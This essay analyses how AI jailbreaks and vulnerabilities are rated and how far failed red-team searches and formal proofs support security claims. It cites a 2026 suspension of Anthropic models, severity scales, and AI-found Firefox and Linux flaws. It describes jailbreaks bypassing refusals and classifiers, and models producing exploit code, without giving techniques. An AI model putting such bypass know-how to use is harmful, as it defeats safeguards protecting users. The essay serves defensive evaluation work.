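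Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration acted on national-security grounds, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models to bypass protections against malicious use. That fear explains why a jailbreak might matter, but not why this one justified a suspension. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

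Anthropic replied the same day that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without any bypass. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and based in statute, but said a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a commercial model. It argued that applying that standard for recalls to every developer would essentially stop all new model releases.

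Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify them too. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the report's examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, although it comes from Anthropic, whose product was under suspension.

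Anthropic's description of the behaviour is less convincing. It called the work "routine defensive cybersecurity" and placed it in the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. But in the list of harms it published in July, Anthropic classed exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers are supposed to block for Fable 5. It classed finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as low-risk. By this list, most of Amazon's findings look minor, but the exploit code looks like a safeguard failure, even if the code was of little use to an attacker.

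Anthropic then added its new classifier to block the technique, which caused more false alarms for users who had already complained that the safeguards were too broad. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the new classifier did little to limit what an attacker could learn with this technique, while programmers whose harmless requests it blocked lost access to the better model.

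According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says CAISI also verified Anthropic's figure for how often the new classifier blocks the technique (over 99%), but Anthropic's post does not mention such a check. If CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, that is hard to reconcile with the suspension.

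On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove describes as more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Bove does not quote him on how severe the jailbreak was.

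In October, Anthropic relaxed the blocks for some security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access for people and organisations whose identity and work the company has checked. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of 10 multistage hacking challenges. With the ordinary safeguards, the system blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the tier for defensive work, it blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. In the tier for authorised simulated attacks, it blocked none, and the model completed 34. Any rating of a jailbreak therefore has to take into account who the user is, because the same output can be a safeguard failure for one user and permitted for another.

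### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a scale of its own, which it published in July as an early draft. It had worked on the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations use its Mythos models for defence. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

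| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of task or target |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can look it up |

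If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer adds the four numbers to get a provisional level, which can be raised but not lowered. Anthropic gives three reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick remedy; or the jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a materially greater risk.

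Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. In two hypothetical cases set in that month, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw when no other tool can, so the jailbreak counts as severe. In the third case, a jailbroken present-day model does essentially the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain and the CJS level are both zero. Log4Shell's CVSS score was 10.0, and it did not fall when scanners began detecting the flaw.

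A moving baseline makes sense for measuring what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. However, a developer's worst open jailbreak can fall from critical to informational because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The first developer can then say that it has no critical jailbreaks, even though nobody has fixed the flaw and attackers have more ways to get the same help. An assurance that uses such a scale should therefore give the date of the rating and name the tools used for comparison.

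A developer can also lower a jailbreak's total score by persuading the finder to stay silent, because a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on discoverability. Silence does reduce the immediate danger, but the finder may publish the technique or someone else may find it the following week, and the developer would then have to score it again.

### Later and rival scales

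In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, and invited comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the forum advises against relying on it in the meantime. The forum uses much the same criteria as the CJS draft, but scores each from 0 to 3 and groups them in pairs. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood together determine the final rating, which ranges from low to critical.

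The forum defines its top marks more precisely. A capability gain of 3 means that the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one with no safeguards. A scope of 3 means that the jailbreak works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of hacking, which is much easier to test than Anthropic's "wide range". The forum also uses the capability gain as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The CJS draft instead adds the scores together, so a jailbreak that adds little capability could still get a fairly high total by being broad, easy to use and well known.

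0DIN, a business that pays researchers for jailbreaks through a bug bounty, has taken a different approach. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* produces a score from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects, BM is the share of tested models it affects, RT is the share of tested subjects it affects, and FD is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five developers, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%, scores 6.95.

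A jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject but affects only one of the ten models, the most capable in the world, would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 6.65, slightly less than 0DIN's example. On Anthropic's scale, it could be critical, because the most capable model could help an attacker most. JEF gives 40% of the weight to how many developers and models a technique affects and does not compare the output with what attackers could already obtain.

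JEF suits a buyer who has to compare many submissions. To qualify for 0DIN's bounty, a jailbreak also has to work on at least one model outside the group that 0DIN considers too easy to break, and that group includes xAI's Grok. This rule is sensible for a bounty buyer, but a customer who uses Grok would still want to know about the excluded jailbreaks.

### What a shared scale would have settled

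On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that led to the June directive would have been rated CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything in the report. This is unsurprising, because Anthropic published the scale after the dispute and based the first criterion on its main argument in that dispute.

The scale would still have been useful because it would have directed both sides to a question they could test. Anthropic compared models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The government might have worried that the same technique would reveal others that no other model could find. Testers could have checked this by applying the technique to software with flaws that are harder to find and comparing the results with those of other models. Finding such vulnerabilities would have raised the estimated capability gain, and finding none would have strengthened Anthropic's case.

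A common scale would also have let officials compare one company's jailbreaks with another's. For instance, the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that CNAS describes would presumably have scored higher for breadth than the jailbreak Amazon reported.

It would not have determined how severe a jailbreak must be before a government withdraws a product. Two officials could agree on a rating of CJS-2 and still disagree about whether a model with hundreds of millions of users should stay on the market. An agreed score also would not have resolved the other disagreements between the government and Anthropic, whose relationship was poor. Bove recalls that the Department of Defense had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. He also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw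 Fable voluntarily.

### Developers who score their own flaws

Anthropic had already judged another claim against its own product that month. Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic said the hacker had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, and had not obtained meaningful help with a dangerous task. It added that some of the outputs came from other models and that the rest contained only public information.

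The finding was minor if Anthropic was right about the outputs, but getting past refusals still defeats a safeguard, because Anthropic's redeployment post counts trained refusal among the model's defences. Rating the finding CJS-0 would have kept it on the record, where others could challenge the rating. Anthropic instead denied that it was a jailbreak, which kept it out of any count of jailbreaks. A developer can shorten its list of flaws in the same way, by reclassifying some as expected behaviour.

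An article in Resilient Cyber expects any scale owned by AI developers to have a credibility problem, and prefers that a body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit, run it. The same objection applies to the Frontier Model Forum's framework, since the forum's members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. The article's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project, so he has a stake in the choice too.

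Giving a neutral body control of the scale would not be enough if developers still applied it in private. The person who finds a flaw should be able to score it independently, and the developer should publish both scores and explain any difference. Anthropic's reporting channel for hacking-related jailbreaks allows some of this. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, anyone can report a jailbreak there without signing a confidentiality agreement and may publish it after agreeing the timing with the company. However, Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks is much more restrictive.

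### Several smaller flaws together

A developer can score every flaw honestly and still miss a critical problem, because attackers can use several flaws in sequence. Suppose one flaw lets a stranger run a few commands on a server as an ordinary user, with limited ability to read or change data (6.5 under CVSS 3.1, or medium). A second flaw lets any ordinary user on that server take complete control of it (7.8, or high). An attacker who uses the first flaw and then the second can take over the server from the internet, without an account or help from a user. Scored as a single attack, the combination gets 9.8, the same as the critical flaw in the earlier example.

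The CVSS 3.1 guidance allows analysts to score a chain of vulnerabilities as a whole, but a developer who reports only individual scores can still claim to have no critical vulnerabilities if each one scores below critical. The CJS draft also leaves the choice to the scorer, who may raise the level for linked findings but doesn't have to.

Jailbreaks can combine in a similar way. If three narrow jailbreaks each unlock a different step of the same cyber attack, together they may be as useful to an attacker as one broad jailbreak, even though each would score low for breadth. To catch such combinations, the developer needs a single list of open findings across the model, its safeguards and its infrastructure, and someone has to rate complete attack routes through the system as well as individual flaws.

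### "Critical" as a level of capability

OpenAI uses "Critical" to rate how dangerous a model's abilities are, rather than the severity of its flaws. The rating is part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need before release. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* explains, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

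In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, published in September, named it OpenAI's first model at that level. The rating was a judgement about Astra's capabilities and did not mean that anyone had found a critical vulnerability in the product.

A model with a Critical capability rating could, in principle, have safeguards that no tester has broken, and a simple chatbot with no dangerous abilities could run on a server with a vulnerability that scores 9.8 on CVSS. Capability and vulnerability ratings are still connected, because a jailbreak can give an attacker more help when the model is more capable. A developer who raises a model's capability rating should therefore rescore its open jailbreaks, since one that was minor before may now give an attacker serious help.

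## What a search that found nothing allows one to conclude

Severity scales apply only to flaws that somebody has found. A developer who has found no serious flaw has a record of failed attacks instead. If those attacks were a random sample, the developer can use statistics to draw a definite conclusion from them. But real attackers don't pick their attacks at random, which limits how far that conclusion applies.

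### The limit after n failures

Suppose a tester makes n attempts to break a system. Each has the same unknown chance p of success, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make this very unlikely, so a long run of failures is evidence that p is small. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the 95% upper limit:

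(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is roughly 3/n.

FAR.AI made 1,000 attempts in a random search for universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, and none succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a rate of 0.3% would also fit the result. At that rate, 231 further random attempts would have an even chance of including a success, since 0.997^231 is about 0.5. FAR.AI drew its attacks from more than 100 million combinations, so a rate of 0.3% would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

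If the true rate were 0.3%, one search in 20 would still find nothing. A developer who commissioned many searches and published only those that found nothing could therefore build an impressive record by chance. Anyone judging such a record needs to know how many searches the developer commissioned.

### Where the assumptions fail

Testers often try many versions of the same idea, and if one version fails, the others probably will too. In an extreme case, 1,000 attempts might consist of 100 near-copies of each of 10 ideas, which amount to only 10 independent attempts. The limit would then be 26%.

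The scoring must also detect successful attempts. If it misses a quarter of them, the upper limit on the success rate after 1,000 attempts rises from 0.3% to 0.4%. If the developer changes the classifiers halfway through, the result is two smaller searches of different systems.

Attackers most seriously undermine the assumption that future attempts will resemble past ones. The formula gives an upper limit on the success rate only for attacks chosen in the same way as the tester's. Suppose one in a million possible attacks works. A random search of 1,000 will almost certainly find none that work, and the 0.3% limit will be correct for random attacks. But an attacker who studies the defence may find a working attack after a few dozen tries and then reuse it, succeeding nearly 100% of the time against the same system.

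If the 198,000 failed attempts on Anthropic's newest defences had been independent random trials, the upper limit on the success rate would have been about one in 66,000 attempts. That figure could not have been used to predict the result of UK AISI's later automated attack.

The limit also depends on the searcher's ability. In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan ran several AI models on Linux code that contained a flaw he already knew about. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to find it in 100 runs, which puts the limit on that model's success rate at about 3% per run. OpenAI's o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs. A developer who had only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have calculated the limit correctly and still underestimated what an attacker with o3 could do.

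### Very low failure rates

Even if every assumption holds, testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that some systems need. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, engineers who studied aircraft software, showed this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for systems that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on 1,000 machines running in parallel.

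Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an observer should believe after watching a system run for t hours without failing. If the observer began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the chance that the system will survive another s hours is

t / (t + s)

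After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore one half. To be 99% sure of getting through the next 1,000 hours, the observer would need to have seen 99,000 hours without a failure, which is more than 11 years. An observer who starts out more confident will also end up more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the starting belief, which needs its own justification.

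By the same reasoning, after a 1,000-attempt search that found nothing, an observer with no prior opinion should expect an even chance that the next 1,000 random attacks will all fail too. This is slightly more reassuring than the earlier figure of 231 because it averages over all possible success rates, whereas the earlier figure assumed the worst rate that the search could not rule out.

A popular AI service may need a very low attack success rate because it faces so many attempts. Suppose attackers make a million random attempts each month, and the developer wants to expect fewer than one success a year. The success rate must then be below one in 12 million, and showing this would take about 36 million failed attempts. A testing program might run that many, but any success, or any change to the model or its safeguards, would restart the count.

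Adding layers does not avoid the problem. Two classifiers that each miss one attack in 1,000 will both miss the same attack only once in a million if their errors are independent, but an odd phrasing that gets past one may well get past the other. Butler and Finelli made this objection to aircraft designs that run several independently written programs side by side. To show that the programs almost never fail together, engineers would need about as much testing as for a single highly reliable program.

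### Estimating how many flaws remain

When a search has found some flaws, analysts can use them to estimate how many it missed. One method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks and releases them, and later checks how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a system and another team, working separately, finds 10, with 4 in common. The second team found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws, its 10 imply a total of 30:

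total ≈ 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Between them, the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain unfound.

When the numbers are this small, a single disagreement about whether two reports describe the same flaw could change the estimate a great deal. With five flaws in common, the formula would give 24 in total and 7 unfound. With three in common, it would give 40 in total and 21 unfound. Such disagreements are hard to settle for software and harder for jailbreaks, because two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness.

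A more serious problem is that some flaws are harder to find than others. If the system also contained 70 flaws that neither team's methods could detect, the two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 30. Teams with similar training and tools therefore tend to produce estimates that are too low. If the teams divide the system between them, the estimate is too high instead, because their lists have few flaws in common even if together they have found nearly everything.

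AI searchers may share blind spots in this way. Cloudflare, a US internet infrastructure company, tested Claude Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Cloudflare reports in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that other advanced models found a fair number of the same underlying bugs. The overlap might mean that few bugs remain, or that all the models notice the same kinds of bug. Capture–recapture cannot distinguish these cases.

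The method also gives no answer if neither team found anything. A developer who has found no critical flaws can apply it to less serious ones, but must then assume that critical flaws are about as easy to find.

The other method, the Good–Turing estimate, can be useful even when testers have found no flaws at all. Marcel Böhme, who wrote *Guarantees in Security*, applied it to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018). A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of automatically generated inputs to software to see what makes it fail. Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist recording species, where each "species" is a kind of behaviour, such as a particular path through the code. The chance that the next input will show a new behaviour is approximately

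(number of behaviours seen exactly once) / (number of inputs tried)

If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and seen 50 behaviours exactly once each, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about one in 20,000. Any of the million inputs could have been the last one tried, and it would have shown something new only if no other input had shown the same behaviour. That is true of 50 of them. If triggering an undiscovered flaw would count as a new behaviour, the chance that the next input triggers one is at most about one in 20,000.

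Years of fuzzing can miss serious flaws. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found such flaws in projects that others had fuzzed for years. One was in CGIF, a library for handling image files. Triggering it required a very specific sequence of operations, so tests could have run every line of the code and taken every branch without exposing it. A fuzzer that counted lines and branches could therefore have stopped detecting new behaviours while the flaw remained. *Guarantees in Security* gives a simpler example from Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions. Suricata had been fuzzed for years when a person reading the code found a one-line division by zero that could have let an attacker crash it.

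The estimate can also be too low because many modern fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached interesting parts of the code, so their chance of reaching a hidden flaw increases over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, and proposed corrections. But even a corrected estimate applies only to the fuzzer's next input, and an attacker may choose inputs in another way.

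### Three searches of Firefox

The Firefox browser is a good test of these warnings because skilled people had already examined it for years when several AI models searched it in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these searches, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them as high severity. The model had scanned nearly 6,000 files, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

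Mozilla then used Claude Mythos Preview, which found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One of the published examples was 20 years old, and fuzzers had missed another for years. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The company wrote that it still had not found all the hidden bugs.

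Mozilla rated none of the 271 "critical", a rating it reserves for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. It could truthfully have announced that Mythos Preview had found no critical vulnerabilities in Firefox, even though it makes no technical distinction between critical and high. But the 180 high-severity flaws do not necessarily give attackers 180 ways to take over a user's computer. Mozilla rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause, generally without building an exploit, and an attacker usually needs several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection.

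In November, OpenAI said its researchers had found 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox using GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* attributes both the total and the statement that Mozilla rated all 81 as high to OpenAI. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed part of this in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*. He says the model uncovered previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities even after several generations of AI models had helped to harden the browser, but he does not give a number. OpenAI also said that 30 flaws Mozilla already knew about were more serious than earlier reports had indicated.

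The fall from 180 high-severity flaws to 81 is weak evidence that Firefox is running out of them, because the two searches used different models and probably different amounts of effort. Some of the 81 may also be in code that Mozilla added after April. High-severity findings had earlier risen from 14 in the Opus search to 180 in the Mythos search, because Mythos was better at finding flaws. Capture–recapture would not help estimate how many flaws remain, because it relies on overlap between the two lists of findings. Mozilla had fixed most of the earlier findings before the later search began, so the lists could hardly overlap.

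### The Linux count

OpenAI's figures for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used in phones and cloud servers, are much larger but have less outside confirmation. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published on 4 November, describes an automated search with the model later released as GPT-6 Cyber. The company says it produced working exploits for 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

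Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) explains how OpenAI arrived at the figure of 948. AI agents selected about 7% of the code, mainly the parts that ordinary users can reach, and listed 2,308 possible bugs. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these. The system then wrote 1,169 exploits, which by OpenAI's count used 948 distinct flaws. OpenAI had added an independent check because human reviewers of an earlier run found that 20 of 200 supposed successes used a different flaw from the one assigned.

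Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown; somebody had already found the other 360. According to OpenAI, ten days after the search began, 61 of the flaws had been patched in the main version of Linux, 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were being publicly reported and discussed. The 61 patches are the strongest confirmation, because maintainers have to accept a patch before it enters the kernel and anyone can look it up.

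| Search | Result | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 flaws, 14 of them high severity | Anthropic's count, with ratings by Mozilla |
| Firefox, Claude Mythos Preview | 271 flaws, 180 of them high severity | Mozilla |
| Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber | 81 high-severity flaws | OpenAI's count; Mozilla confirms new high-severity flaws, without a number |
| Linux, GPT-6 Cyber | 948 exploitable flaws | OpenAI's count; maintainers had accepted patches for 61 |

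The kernel maintainers' records support the general picture. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500, mostly because people were searching with AI tools. This rise came before OpenAI's October run. Many of the findings were minor flaws in obscure code, and some were false alarms, so the higher count does not mean that attackers gained as many useful openings. On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, adding "that sounds lovely if true", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*.

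The Tribune reports that in OpenAI's comparisons between models, GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 vulnerabilities using the same system. If OpenAI's counts are right, a developer who fixed everything GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit would still have left hundreds of flaws that the next model could exploit. A later search of the same code by GPT-5.6 Sol might then have found nothing.

### A lower bound on cost

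A search that found nothing supports a claim about how much a successful attack would cost. If n random attempts fail, the success rate is probably no more than 3/n, so an attacker using the same method would need at least n/3 attempts on average. If the search cost $30,000, this suggests that a successful attack costs at least $10,000 on average. A lucky attacker could pay less. If the success rate is 3/n, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding after spending about $7,000.

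No such formula exists for expert red-teaming, because the attempts are neither random nor independent. The developer can report that a team with certain skills and access spent a certain number of days and found no critical vulnerability. This suggests that a similar team would probably need more than a trivial effort to find one, but the inference has no confidence level.

In both cases, the claim applies only to the methods tried and the date of the search. The price of an exploit can change quickly, as it has for Linux. According to Help Net Security, two hacking competitions have historically paid $20,000 and $70,000 for exploits of the kind OpenAI produced. OpenAI spent about $1.2 million on its October run, or roughly $1,280 per exploitable flaw, or about $2,060 if only the 588 new flaws are counted. These are averages over a very large run and cover only the use of the model, not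 the staff who built the system and checked its results. Even so, anyone who had used the competition prizes to estimate the cost of an attack would probably have greatly overestimated it.

A lack of findings may also mean that nobody had much reason to look. *Guarantees in Security* argues that a system may seem secure only until attackers have an incentive to break it, and that bug bounties and hacking contests create this incentive artificially. An unclaimed prize of $100,000 is therefore better evidence of security than an unclaimed prize of $500, if the other terms are the same.

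### Is a higher cost enough?

Developers can reply that nobody needs a perfectly secure system. Attackers have limited money and time, and many will give up or choose an easier target. On this view, the proper aim of security is to make attacks more expensive and time-consuming, and a search that found nothing is good evidence of progress towards it.

Researchers had escaped one of Firefox's protective layers by exploiting a particular weakness, so Mozilla changed the browser's design to block the whole approach instead of fixing each case. When Mozilla later read the logs of its AI searches, it found many attempts at the same kind of escape, all stopped by the new design. These failures are more informative than a count of unsuccessful attacks, because Mozilla knows why they failed and can expect the new design to stop similar attempts.

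Mozilla also believes that defenders can eventually catch up. The company said an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen, and SecurityWeek quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, rejecting the idea that future models will discover entirely new forms of vulnerability. If he is right, the number of flaws is limited, and each search and repair reduces it. The 81 flaws found later are compatible with this, since Grinstead does not describe them as a new type, but they show that there were more flaws than the earlier searches had found.

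The argument is weaker for jailbreaks, which are harder to fix completely than flaws in code. Attackers can also share them. If one group spends $100,000 finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, everyone else can use it for almost nothing until the developer responds. The cost of discovery then protects the system only until the first success, after which the speed of the repair matters more.

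What the attacker hopes to gain also matters. A cost of $10,000 may be enough to protect a customer-service chatbot, because few people would pay that much to make it misbehave. The same cost would hardly deter a government that wanted help attacking a power grid. Raising the cost is still worthwhile, since it excludes poorer attackers and gives the developer more time to notice an attack. But the developer has to compare the cost with the budget of the attackers in the threat model, and measure it again whenever those attackers gain access to a more capable model.

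## Mathematical proof as an alternative to testing

Testing cannot show that a system has no critical vulnerabilities, but a mathematical proof could, if its assumptions hold. Engineers have proved important security properties of some software, and those proofs have held up well. For a language model, though, they lack a method that works on something that large and a precise statement of what to prove.

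### Specification, model and proof

To verify a program formally, engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. They also need a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on. They then prove that the model satisfies the specification, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step.

For the email assistant, the specification might be that no message leaves the account unless the user has approved that exact message. If engineers prove this about the software that sends mail, no instruction hidden in a stranger's email can make the assistant forward the inbox without the user's approval. The engineers don't need to understand the language model, because the software blocks unapproved messages whatever the model writes. However, the model's output might persuade the user to approve a bad message, or the data might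 leave through another tool.

### The seL4 kernel

One of the best-known verified programs is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof is roughly 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C, and the original verification took about 20 person-years.

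The seL4 team proved that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification describes. It also proved that the kernel stops one program from changing another's data without permission (integrity), blocking its access to resources (availability) or learning its secrets (confidentiality). On some processors the proof extends to the compiled code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team finished the correctness proof in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the code that starts it up. Both findings come from the project itself, but the contrast is good evidence that the proofs work. However, the proofs cover little of a complete system. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that complex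 parts such as memory management lie outside the kernel and its proof.

### What Spectre broke

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit this. Running instructions early changes how quickly the processor can reach certain data afterwards, and a hostile program can measure these delays to infer another program's secrets. Programs running on seL4 could therefore leak information even though the team had proved that seL4 enforces confidentiality.

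*Guarantees in Security* uses Spectre as an example of an "unknown unknown", a property that nobody realises a system needs until an attacker exploits its absence. The seL4 team, however, had acknowledged early on that its proof did not cover timing. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where the team worked, state that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels". Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, likewise write that the verification "has no concept of time". According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the confidentiality proof is still valid, but it applies only to the information routes in the hardware model.

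The two accounts are compatible. *We Need a New Hardware-Software Contract* (Heiser, 2019) describes timing leaks as a "known unknown" for decades and the processor's speculative execution as an unknown unknown until recently. The seL4 team knew it had left out timing, but not that speculative execution would make the omission so serious. A customer who had read only that seL4 had proven confidentiality would have been misled, because the proof did not cover such an attack, as the slides made clear.

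Closing the gap has taken years. The kernel has to separate or clear the processor's temporary stores whenever it switches between programs, and hide how long the switch takes. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that the Intel-type and Arm processors his group examined lacked some of the features needed for this, so some leaks could not be closed. An experimental processor developed with ETH Zürich has those features.

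The proof for seL4 is still unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), a September talk, reports that the group's original plan broke existing proofs in more than 685 places, not counting those the group had already repaired. In separate work on hardware, Lau's *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (2026) develops methods for proving that a processor design leaks nothing beyond what a stated contract allows.

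### Other ways a guarantee can fail

An attacker can break a system even when its security proof is valid. *Guarantees in Security* groups the ways this can happen into several kinds. The specification may omit a property, as with Spectre, or define it too narrowly. An assumption may be false. Researchers found nine assumptions behind the security proofs of two small processor designs and showed how to exploit every one. The flaw may also be at a lower level than the proof covers. Although the SHA-3 cryptographic function itself was sound, a widely used implementation of it contained a memory error that let attackers run their own code.

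Buyers may also misjudge how much of a product the proof covers. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose developers had used formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in part of the Signal messaging system. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges that parts of libcrux, one of the two libraries, are unverified. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) examines the tool that translates such code into a form suitable for proof, and finds that the translation can differ from the original in ways that matter for security.

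Even experts can find it hard to tell what a proof establishes. *Guarantees in Security* recounts that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a full week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures. Sison adds that developers who read the kernel's manual would expect some behaviour that nobody has yet proved.

### Which parts of an AI system can have proofs

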